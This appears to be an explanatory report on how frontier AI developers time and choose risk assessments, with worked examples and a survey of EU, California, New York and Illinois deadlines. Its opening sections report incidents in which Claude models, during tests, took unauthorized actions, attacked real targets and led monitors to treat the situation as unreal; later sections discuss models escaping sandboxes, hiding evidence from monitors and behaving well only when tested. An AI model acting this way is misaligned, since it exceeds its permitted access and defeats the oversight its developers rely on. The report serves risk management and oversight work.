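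Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, also missed a case. While preparing records for METR in August, the company came across other runs that had also had internet access, and among them it found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious as the first four. When an incident triggers a reassessment, the developer should first list everywhere the same failure could have occurred, and treat its first count of incidents as provisional.

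Anthropic paused more than the tests that had failed. It suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported, based on the company's account, that Anthropic also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The incidents had happened in testing, but a model in training can look for a way out of its environment for the same reasons.

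Work resumed when particular safeguards were ready. The company restarted its own evaluations after building a system to detect and block escape attempts as they happened. Outside evaluators had to agree to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task had a solution, state which systems were off limits, and monitor tests in real time. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had restarted, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others needed a better version of the detection system.

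Anthropic restarted most of this work before it had finished investigating why the models had behaved as they did. It had first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. That judgment would suggest a targeted reassessment of the test environments. The later investigation found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

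The finding undermined earlier evidence about the models' tendencies, since Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Restarting work behind stronger barriers was still defensible because the new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests. Separate monitors that review records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the situation as unreal. A developer that begins with a targeted reassessment should therefore be ready to widen it when more is known about the cause.

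### Why triggers need a calendar

Triggers shorten the wait for changes that somebody notices, and scheduled assessments limit the wait for the rest. Let p be the share of changes that triggers catch, d the number of days from such a change to its assessment, and T the number of days between scheduled assessments. A change that the triggers miss waits half an interval on average, so the average time a change goes unassessed is

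p × d + (1 − p) × T / 2

If triggers catch 80% of changes, each within 14 days, and the company assesses every 90 days, the average is

0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 45 ≈ 20 days

With the calendar alone, changes would go unassessed for an average of 45 days. With triggers alone, no scheduled assessment would catch the changes that the triggers missed. If the company used the model for a year, those changes would go unassessed for about six months on average, which would bring the average for all changes to about 48 days. In this example, good triggers alone do slightly worse than a calendar alone.

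The formula assumes that changes happen at random times and that a scheduled assessment finds everything the triggers missed. If each scheduled assessment finds a missed change only half the time, a missed change waits an average of 135 days, and the combined average rises from 20 days to 38. The formula also treats all changes as equally dangerous. The changes that triggers miss may well be more dangerous, because developers write triggers for dangers they already understand.

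The company should count d from the change itself. Anthropic acted two days after OpenAI's disclosure but at least 12 weeks after its own April incidents, so counting from the disclosure would make its triggers look far better than they were.

With the numbers above, halving the response time to seven days reduces the average to about 15 days. Halving the calendar interval reduces it to about 16 days but doubles the number of scheduled assessments. Catching 90% of changes reduces it to about 17 days. A company in this position should probably speed up its response first, unless the changes it misses are much more dangerous than the ones it catches.

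Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar combination for outside evaluators who work inside a developer, with evaluators present continuously and carrying out targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. Where that isn't yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews with follow-up after such events, but only temporarily.

Each scheduled assessment also lets the company estimate p. If triggers caught 12 important changes during the quarter and the scheduled assessment found another three, the share caught is at most 80%, since both may have missed some. The company can also stage a harmless failure, such as switching off a monitor in an isolated test environment, and time how long somebody takes to call for a reassessment.

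## Choosing the technique for the question and the stage

When an assessment is due, either on schedule or because of a trigger, someone has to decide how to carry it out. One assessor might fill in a checklist in an afternoon, while another might question 40 experts over two months. Both could meet their deadlines but would learn very different things.

Koessler and Schuett looked for risk assessment techniques that AGI developers could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 and selected ten. Most of the popular techniques already appeared in IEC 31010, a 2019 standard on such techniques that the International Electrotechnical Commission prepared with ISO to accompany ISO 31000.

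Under that standard, an assessor first establishes who will make the decision, when that person needs an answer, and whether the answer has to be a number or a description. The standard describes about 40 techniques, grouped by purpose, such as finding risks or analysing controls. For example, a manager who must decide by Friday whether to connect a model to the internet mainly needs to know whether the controls would work, so a forecast of AI progress that takes two months to produce would not help her.

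ISO expects the standard's techniques to work best when a problem is moderately complex and some information is available. It warns that conventional techniques might not be useful or meaningful for very novel problems. BSI, the UK's national standards body, says the standard makes no recommendation about how well any technique works in a given situation. A developer therefore has to judge each technique by how it works and where it could mislead.

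### What could go wrong

In a scenario analysis, a group imagines several ways the future could unfold and works out the risks in each. The group might pick two driving forces, such as whether rivals publish their models' weights and whether governments license large training runs, and write a story for each of the four combinations. One or two workshops may be enough. But the method doesn't specify which forces to pick, so the results depend heavily on who attends. Koessler and Schuett note that there is little evidence such scenarios come true, so they are more useful for widening the list of risks than for prediction.

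The fishbone method works backwards from one undesired event, such as a model avoiding shutdown during a test. The assessor writes the event at the head of a diagram, draws a "bone" for each category of cause, such as the model, the staff and the test procedure, and keeps asking how each cause could arise. The assessor can usefully ask whether the model ever goes unchecked, for example during a change of shift. The method takes little time or money, but it leaves out feedback loops, and an assessor who forgets a category will probably miss the causes that belong in it.

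Typologies sort risks by abstract concepts, and taxonomies sort them by observed data. Both can reveal gaps. When Google DeepMind researchers classified published accounts of AI accidents by technical cause and route to catastrophe, they found that some combinations had no accounts. A good classification takes a lot of work (another from Google DeepMind had 23 authors) and will still miss some risks. Koessler and Schuett therefore want developers to keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risks and review them regularly, for example every three or six months.

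### How causes interact and how likely harm is

To make a causal map, a group writes down events and draws arrows from causes to effects. Suppose an incident delays a launch, a rival gets ahead, and managers shorten the next round of testing, which leads to another incident. A list of four separate risks would not show that loop. Mapping takes little time, and software costs at most a few thousand dollars. But an ordinary map doesn't show how likely anything is, so a speculative link can look as solid as a well-established one.

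Cross-impact analysis quantifies such links. Experts estimate how likely each event is by itself and how likely it would be if each other event, taken one at a time, happened. A computer then checks the estimates for consistency and generates likely futures. For example, an expert's estimates are inconsistent if they give event A a 20% chance, event B a 50% chance, and A a 60% chance if B happens, because A and B would then happen together 30% of the time, more often than A happens at all.

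Ten events require 100 estimates from each expert, and 20 events require 400. The exercise can take months. Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of its accuracy and warn that the simulations concentrate on likely futures and may neglect catastrophes.

In the Delphi technique, experts separately estimate how likely something is and give their reasons, then see everyone's answers without names and revise their own, usually over two to four rounds. For near-term forecasts of measurable quantities, this tends to be more accurate than a simple average or an open discussion. The process takes from a few days to several months, and outside experts may need confidential information that a developer won't share.

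Evidence on longer forecasts is thin. Koessler and Schuett found only one study, in which participants predicted whether 18 developments in US mental health care would occur over 30 years and were right about 14. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about 1.5% of the time, but some of the developments may have been easy to predict. Success in forecasting a profession's future is also weak evidence that people can forecast a kind of accident that has never happened.

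### Whether the controls will hold

In a bow tie analysis, the assessor puts one undesired event in the middle of a page, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds the controls that should prevent the event or limit the damage. If the event is a model copying itself, preventive controls might include requiring two people to approve access, and reactive ones might include a scan for copies. The diagram is easy to draw and quickly shows which causes have no control. However, it treats each chain of events as separate, so it can hide a single fault that would disable several controls. The developer also has to protect the diagram, since an attacker could use it as a guide.

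System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents that can happen even when no part has broken. The assessor draws who or what controls the system, what commands each controller can give and what information it receives. The assessor then considers how each command could be unsafe because it is missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time. In an example from Koessler and Schuett, a researcher becomes convinced over many conversations that a model is conscious and secretly gives it internet access.

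The inventors of STPA claim that it finds more causes than other techniques, but some specialists think it may only find different ones. STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, so Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with a bow tie analysis and saving STPA for the complicated parts.

### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

A checklist is a set of questions and rules for a recurring decision, such as "if the tool can change live code, consult the safety team". It takes time to write but is quick to reuse, and it lets many employees evaluate risks without waiting for specialists. But employees who find it a nuisance may tick the boxes without thinking, and a list of known dangers rarely helps them spot unknown ones.

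A risk matrix is a grid that ranks risks by how likely and how severe they are, usually on scales of three to five points. It makes risks easy to compare, but the ranking depends on how finely the assessor divides them. Suppose a company must act on any severe risk with a probability above 10%. A 12% chance that a model reaches the internet exceeds that limit. If the assessor instead lists four routes to the internet with a 3% chance each, none exceeds it, although the total danger is the same. The ranks also can't be added up, because two risks in the lowest category don't necessarily equal one in the next.

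The ISO standard groups checklists with techniques for identifying risks, and matrices with techniques for recording and reporting them. A matrix displays an existing judgement about likelihood and severity, so a developer needs another technique to reach that judgement.

### Techniques the review left out

Koessler and Schuett left out model evaluations and red teaming, two of the techniques that AI developers use most. They excluded evaluations because researchers had designed them specifically for AI, and red teaming because it was an established information security technique. They still think developers need evaluations as well as the ten techniques.

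Model evaluations measure ability, but they aren't enough on their own to determine risk, and their results can be ambiguous. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that one benchmark score probably reflects several abilities, so it may be unclear which one has improved.

In red teaming, people attack the model and its safeguards as an adversary would. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, which expert discussion cannot do. Failed attacks are much weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because thousands of users with a year to try may get past a filter that stopped five people for a week. Red teaming is also a poor way to estimate how often an accident will happen in ordinary use, because the attackers are trying to cause one.

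Uplift studies compare how people perform with and without a model's help. They are slow, but they come closest to measuring the added risk of misuse. Small studies are hard to interpret, however. Suppose 20 of 50 participants complete a laboratory task with the model's help and 15 of 50 complete it without. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the model might help a great deal or not at all. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 700 people in each group.

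A safety case is best prepared after these techniques have produced evidence for it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for structured risk assessments to combine that evidence, but notes that AI developers don't yet use structured techniques widely. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases aren't meant to cover every route to harm or to estimate likelihood and severity. A developer that starts with the safety case could write a convincing argument about the dangers it thought of and miss others.

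Researchers also disagree about two older engineering methods, fault trees and event trees. In a fault tree, an analyst traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. In an event tree, the analyst starts from one event and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Koessler and Schuett excluded both from their ten techniques because they treat events as either happening or not and causes as linear chains. Touzet and colleagues include them because clearly defined steps can be assigned probabilities.

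Both positions are reasonable for different parts of the same risk. An event tree is a good way to analyze whether a model can get through a firewall and past a monitor, because each barrier either stops the model or doesn't. An event tree is a poor way to study how competition affects a company's willingness to delay a launch.

Some of the other exclusions look dated. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett left out techniques for checking that people perform routine tasks reliably, because they saw no routine task at an AGI developer that could lead to catastrophe if done badly. They said developers should reconsider if employees came to oversee a dangerous AI system. By 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were isolating test machines and responding to automated alarms, and mistakes in that work had contributed to real break-ins. Human reliability analysis, which is included in the standard, could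 help a company estimate how often a tired engineer would dismiss a genuine alarm.

### Matching techniques to stages

Koessler and Schuett found no specific trigger for any of the ten techniques. A developer might use bow tie analysis while planning a training run, after an incident, or when no decision is pending. The main exceptions are checklists, which need a concrete decision, as well as scenario analysis and typologies, which suit background work.

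They also advise developers to use several techniques in any given situation. They cite the passage on very novel problems in IEC 31010, but there ISO suggests only that using several techniques might give a partial understanding. Adding techniques helps most when each misses different things. Scenario analysis works forwards and the fishbone method works backwards, so each may find causes the other misses. Two rounds of forecasting by the same experts would probably repeat the same mistakes.

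The table shows one way to match techniques to stages. A company with little time should start with the first technique in each row.

| Stage | Question | Suitable techniques | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | What could go wrong? | Fishbone method, typologies, scenario analysis | There is no model to test yet, and later assessments can reuse the results |
| Before the main training run | Which dangerous abilities are likely, and could the company contain them? | Bow tie analysis, evaluations of small models, Delphi technique | The company can already examine its controls, but must forecast the model's abilities |
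| Reinforcement learning | Could the model, its tasks and its overseers interact badly? | Evaluations of checkpoints, STPA | Behaviour is changing, and controls can fail without anything breaking |
| Before a dangerous test | What would happen if the model succeeded? | Checklist, fishbone method | Similar tests recur, and both techniques are quick |
| Internal use | What does the model do in real work, and do the controls hold? | Analysis of monitoring records, bow tie analysis, red teaming | Real use provides data on how often failures occur |
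| Release | How much could the model help an attacker, and is the remaining risk acceptable? | Red teaming, uplift studies, risk matrix, safety case | Outsiders will try to defeat the safeguards, and managers need one overall judgement |
| After release | What has changed? | Checklist, updated bow tie analysis, causal mapping | Most changes are small, but several together can create a new danger |
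| Large strategic decisions | How will rivals respond? | Causal mapping, Delphi technique, cross-impact analysis | The answer depends on many events that influence one another |

OpenAI has used forecasters for a decision of the kind in the last row. According to Koessler and Schuett, professional forecasters told the company before the release of GPT-4 that delaying the launch would reduce competitive pressure. A Delphi study could also have estimated how much a delay of one month or six months would reduce that pressure. Koessler and Schuett also stress that such findings are useful only if the company's procedures ensure that they influence the decision.

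### Following one risk through a model's life

One example is the risk that a model acts outside its permitted environment, such as by reaching the internet from a test machine. The company and numbers in the example are invented.

During planning, the safety team uses a fishbone diagram to list possible causes. Some depend on the model, such as its skill at finding software flaws. Others are independent of the model, such as a connection somebody forgot to close, a password left in a file, or a badly designed task that can only be finished by leaving the environment. The company can fix these straight away, without knowing how capable the model will be. Anthropic's 2026 test incidents began with a cause of this kind.

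Before the main training run, the hardest question left is whether the model could find an unknown flaw in its isolation. To estimate the likelihood, the company runs a Delphi study with 12 experts. It gives them the planned design, data and computing power, along with results from similar models, as Koessler and Schuett suggest. First-round estimates range from 1% to 40%. The experts with high estimates explain that they expect the model to practise hacking during reinforcement learning, while those with low estimates don't expect this. The company tells them that it does plan such practice, and second-round estimates range from 10% to 30%.

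The study has shown that half the panel held a wrong assumption, which is probably more useful than the new range. The team then draws a bow-tie diagram, finds that isolation is the only control against an unknown flaw, and adds a monitor that can pause the run.

Shortly before reinforcement learning begins, the team uses STPA to examine the pause command. They find that even when the monitor works, the engineer on duty responds and the command goes through, the command only stops new tasks from starting. A task already under way can run for another three hours. The engineer can also restart the run before anyone has checked whether the model reached another machine. The bow-tie diagram did not show either problem because it represented the monitor only as a labelled box.

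The team can now also run evaluations on checkpoints. It builds a sealed copy of the environment, plants several weaknesses in it, and records how often the model finds them and how often it exploits them. A model that finds a weakness and reports it needs different safeguards from one that exploits it.

Internal use then supplies data on how often the model tries to leave in ordinary work. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for combining such data with expert judgement. Suppose the experts expected the model to try in one session in 1,000, and the company gives that estimate as much weight as 1,000 sessions of data. In the first 20,000 sessions, the monitors record four attempts. The combined estimate is

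(1 + 4) / (1,000 + 20,000) ≈ 0.024%

or about one session in 4,200. The experts' opinion now has about 5% of the weight. If the monitors noticed only half of the attempts, the true estimate would be about 0.043%, so the team should also test the monitors.

The company can put this rate into the bow tie. At 100,000 sessions a month, it should expect about 24 attempts. If isolation stops 99% of them and the monitor catches 90% of the rest, an unnoticed escape would happen about every three and a half years. That calculation assumes the two controls fail independently. If the monitor gets its records from the same machine that the model breaks into, a model that escapes might also be able to hide the evidence. In the worst case, the monitor would catch none of the escapes, and the company would have an unnoticed one about every four months.

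These rates are weaker evidence about use after release, because customers run the model in their own environments. The company hires a red team to try the tools customers will have, including some badly configured ones. It then writes a safety case that covers only the products it hosts, since it has no evidence about how well customers isolate their machines. Managers compare the remaining risk with the limit they set during planning.

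After release, staff use a checklist before adding any tool, and the team compares each incident with the original fishbone diagram. If a model escapes through a route not on the diagram, the team has to look for missing causes again before updating any probabilities, because better estimates won't make up for an incomplete list of causes.

### Calculating what a test is worth

Koessler and Schuett advise developers to consider the value of information when choosing between cheaper and more expensive techniques. Information is valuable if it could change a decision for the better. Calculating this value before running a test shows how much a company should be willing to pay for it.

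Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it without extra safeguards would cost 1,000 units, where a unit could be a million dollars. The safeguards cost 30 units and remove the danger. If the company doesn't test the model, releasing it without the safeguards has an expected cost of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, so the company should pay 30 for them.

It could first run test A, which costs 5, detects 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. Or it could run test B, which costs 15, detects 95% and gives a false alarm for 5%. If it installs safeguards only after an alarm, its expected cost is

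cost of the test + chance of an alarm × 30 + chance of a missed danger × 1,000

For test A, the chance of an alarm is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5%, and the chance of a missed danger is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%. The expected cost is 5 + 4.05 + 10, or about 19. For test B, the chances are 9.5% and 0.25%, and the expected cost is 15 + 2.85 + 2.5, or about 20. The company would spend 30 units without a test, so it saves about 11 with A and about 10 with B.

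Now suppose the danger would cost 4,000. If test A finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 5% to about 1.2%, but the expected loss is still 46, so the company should install the safeguards anyway. Because it would install them whatever the result, the 5 units it pays for test A are wasted. If test B finds nothing, the chance falls below 0.3% and the expected loss is 11, so the company can skip the safeguards. Test B still saves about 2 units overall.

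| Approach | Expected cost if the danger costs 1,000 | Expected cost if it costs 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Install safeguards without a test | 30 | 30 |
| Run test A first | 19 | 35 |
| Run test B first | 20 | 28 |

Test A can still be useful as a first step. At 4,000 units, the company could install safeguards if A raises an alarm and run B only if it doesn't. This costs about 26 units, less than B alone, if the two tests make independent mistakes. If A also misses every dangerous model that B misses, the cost rises to about 34, which is worse than installing the safeguards without any test. This would happen if a model recognised both tests and behaved well in them. Combining techniques that fail for different reasons is therefore more important than using many techniques.

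The example also shows why it matters who bears the risk. At a danger of 1,000, both tests save money by allowing the company to skip safeguards that would have removed the danger completely. Test A leaves an expected harm of 10 units and test B leaves 2.5. If that harm falls on the public, a company that counts only its own spending will compare a cost of about 9 for A with 18 for B and choose A, which misses more. An assessor has to include harm to outsiders in the calculation, or a company can use a value-of-information argument to excuse weak testing.

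For the largest catastrophes, the calculation often favours safeguards whatever the test finds. Test B stops being useful once the danger would cause a loss of more than about 10,900 units, because even a 0.3% chance of that loss is too high to accept. But real safeguards rarely remove a danger completely, and some cost far more than 30 units. A test is worth more when the alternative is to cancel a model or when managers need to know which of several safeguards to strengthen.

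### Estimating the likelihood of unprecedented events

A critic could object that the 5% in this example is made up, since there is no past record to calculate it from or for experts to learn from. Breaking the risk into steps doesn't necessarily help. If an estimate multiplies five probabilities and each could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 12 if the errors are independent and 243 if they all go in the same direction.

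Numbers can also give managers unjustified confidence. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantifying AI risk, warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, even when their accuracy is doubtful. They also warn that standard statistics can understate the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure. After 100 failed attempts to fool a filter, the next may be more likely to succeed than the first was, because the attacker knows what doesn't work.

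Koessler and Schuett share much of this concern, so they preferred qualitative techniques. But they think developers should at least try to quantify risks, because numbers make concerns more concrete and easier to compare. Two managers can agree that a disaster is "unlikely" when one means 10% and the other means one in a million. If they write down the numbers, they can see that they disagree and look for the reason.

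Even a company that refuses to estimate a risk acts on an implied estimate. If it declines to spend 30 units to remove a danger that would cost 1,000, it is acting as though the chance is below 3%. It can therefore ask its experts the simpler question of whether the chance is above or below 3%. If they give a range of 5% to 30%, it should install the safeguards even though it doesn't know the exact number. If the danger would cost 4,000, the threshold falls to 0.75%.

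This reply works less well when the range includes the dividing line. An estimate of "somewhere between 0.1% and 20%" doesn't settle whether to spend the 30 units, and taking the midpoint would hide that. The company could run a test that might narrow the range, or install the safeguards because an avoidable catastrophe is worse than an unnecessary expense. It should record which it chose, so that nobody later mistakes a cautious decision for a precise forecast.

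A developer can also test its experts on questions that will soon have answers, such as whether the next checkpoint will pass a hacking test or how many times monitors will record a model trying to leave its environment next month. Touzet and colleagues recommend training experts to match their confidence to their accuracy and choosing a varied panel so that individual biases partly cancel out. Good short-term forecasts don't prove that an expert can predict a catastrophe, but an expert who is regularly wrong about next month's results shouldn't have much influence on the estimate of catastrophic risk.

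When even a rough range seems indefensible, Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing likelihood in the risk matrix with vulnerability, meaning how exposed people would be if the threat appeared. An assessor may have no idea how likely a model is to try to escape, but can find out whether anything would stop it, how quickly staff would notice, and whether they could shut it down. Those answers can justify closing an open network connection today. They are less useful for deciding how much to spend on defending against an unlikely threat, because that depends on how unlikely it is.

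## Dates and triggers set by law

Developers can choose most of their own assessment techniques, but laws now set some of their reporting deadlines. The European Union has the most detailed timetable. California, New York and Illinois have passed shorter laws that closely resemble one another.

### Who has to follow the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" of the most capable general-purpose models. Systemic risk means large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply, and its chapter on safety and security sets out the timing rules. Companies that sign the code must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful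 manipulation.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act. For models released before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

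### When the Code requires an assessment

A signatory must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It must reassess the model if something materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, and it must reassess its most capable models on the market every six months. It doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still hold, so some reassessments can be targeted.

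The Code's examples of undermining events include further training, new tools, more computation at run time, better test methods, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. If a company deliberately changes a model on the market, it must finish the assessment and update its report before customers get the change. If it learns of a problem another way, it need only finish within "a reasonable amount of time", which is much vaguer than the 14 days Delaney and colleagues proposed.

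The company can skip the six-monthly update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report. The second exemption is a weakness because the company decides whether anything has changed. If outsiders have quietly found a way around an unchanged model's filters, the company has no deadline to check for it.

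If capabilities double every four months, a six-month interval also calls for a buffer of about 3.4. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, but it lets the company decide how large that margin should be.

Between full assessments, signatories must run lighter tests, which can be automated. Each company chooses its own trigger points, based on factors such as time, training compute, stage of development, user access or new tools. It justifies them in its framework, the document that describes how it manages risk. The Code gives no numbers, so a company could test after every doubling of effective compute, as METR's template suggests, or argue for testing less often.

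The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate length for the full tests, for most risks and methods. A company can therefore justify a shorter period, but critics can use the figure to judge whether a launch was rushed. Outside evaluators should also get adequate time under the Code. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days.

The company must send a report on the model to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, by the time of release. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as an interim version explains why the risk is acceptable. The company must also review its framework within 12 months of release, or sooner if it has reason to doubt the framework. The review covers whether the framework is good enough and whether the company followed it.

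### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A company has fewer duties for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. For each risk, it must show that the new model creates no materially different way for harm to occur, scores no higher on relevant quick tests, and has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The company must still assess the new model before release, but it doesn't need outside evaluators. If the model meets these conditions for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

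Suppose a cheaper version of a model scores 31% on hacking tests, compared with 34% for the original. The cheaper version would probably qualify with respect to cyberattack risk. If it also refuses fewer dangerous biology requests than the original, it would not qualify with respect to biological weapons risk, even if it knows less biology.

The older model must normally have passed a full assessment, but a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference without one. This exception matters little at the frontier, where a new model is likely to score higher than anything from 2025. A bigger concern is that small gains in ability could add up. Companies can disregard gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the Code doesn't clearly prevent them from using each new model as the reference for the next.

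If the company later finds that the reference model was not safe, it has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. During that time, a model that no outsider has tested could remain on sale, although the company would still have to reassess it if the discovery materially undermined the case for its safety.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of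 certain kinds.

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators, and it can form part of a system card. Giving a few business partners access counts as release, but giving outsiders access mainly to test the model does not. The law doesn't limit how old the tests may be. Each developer defines in its own framework when a change is substantial.

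The developer must publish this framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and explain why within 30 days.

Every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer proposes the alternative schedule in writing, and the law neither defines "reasonable" nor requires the office to approve it. It is also unclear whether "any assessment" means the developer must carry out a new assessment each quarter or only pass on those it has made. Assessing every quarter is safer for the developer, since a summary of an old assessment would give the office little information about a model that has changed.

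These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. That protects details an attacker could use, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has sent one on time.

### Legal deadlines for incidents

In California, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

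The EU Code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

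The laws' definitions matter as much as their deadlines. The Hugging Face break-in would fit the EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fairly easily. Most of California's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applied.

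Both sets of deadlines start when the company discovers an incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to notice one. Anthropic didn't discover its January 2026 break-in until August, so a 15-day limit would have started about seven months after it happened.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to California's, including the framework and the requirement to report on internal use every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". A developer can therefore prepare much the same documents for both states. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced that companies would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that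 one had occurred.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law also requires a transparency report at release and a yearly review of the framework. Developers must send regular summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's emergency management agency and report critical safety incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

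Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. A company that qualified on 1 December 2027 would become subject to it on 29 February 2028. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but its framework duties also begin in 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

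The table lists the main documents that a large developer must produce, assuming that it has signed the EU Code.

| Law | Event or date | Document due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The company's own trigger points | Record of lighter tests | AI Office, on request |
| EU Code | Release in the EU | Model report | AI Office |
| EU Code | Material change, or six months for the most capable models | Updated model report, within five business days of internal approval | AI Office |
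| EU Code | 12 months after release, or earlier doubts about the framework | Framework review, plus any updated framework within five business days of approval | AI Office receives the updated framework |
| EU Code | Serious incident | First report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | Transparency report, by release | Public |
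| SB 53 | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Summary of internal-use assessments | Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Yearly review that leads to a material change | New framework and reasons, within 30 days | Public |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority for imminent danger |
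| RAISE Act | Release, framework review and internal use | Largely as in California | Public or state |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | Report within 72 hours | State |
| SB 315 | Release and framework review | Transparency report and framework | Public |
| SB 315 | Regular intervals | Summary of internal-use assessments | Emergency management agency |
| SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Report within 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
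| SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | Independent audit | The audited developer, with publication duties |

### One model through 2028

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code gives its staff access to a new model on 10 January 2028, releases it in Europe and the US on 13 March, and updates it on 12 June. It sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter.

None of these laws requires the company to send anyone an assessment before 10 January. The Code calls for lighter tests at the company's own trigger points, which might include the start of internal use. In the US, the company must follow its framework's rules for extensive internal use, including any promise to do a full assessment at that point.

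The release has firmer dates. The company must publish the transparency report by 13 March and give the AI Office the model report by the same date, or by 3 April if the Office accepts an interim version. It must start the full tests by 14 February to give testers 20 business days, unless it can defend a shorter period. Even a 14 February start leaves no working days for fixing problems and comes five weeks after staff began using the model.

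The first quarterly summary is due on 31 March. By then staff have used the model for more than 11 weeks, and the public has had it for 18 days. If the company had chosen a six-monthly schedule and the states considered it reasonable, the summary could arrive on 30 June. The duty is meant to reveal the risks of internal use, but for this model the states would learn about those risks only after release.

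What the company must do in June depends on what the update changes. If the update lets the model browse the web and run code for hours, the company will probably have to complete a new EU assessment and update its report before 12 June. California also requires a new transparency report if the change is substantial under the company's own framework. If the update only fixes a spelling error in the menu, the company doesn't have to file anything.

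After a June report, the next six-monthly EU update is due by 12 December, unless an exemption applies. Without the June report, it would have been due by 13 September. The company must review its EU framework by 13 March 2029. It becomes subject to the Illinois audit duty in 2028, and the auditor will examine its compliance with the state's law.

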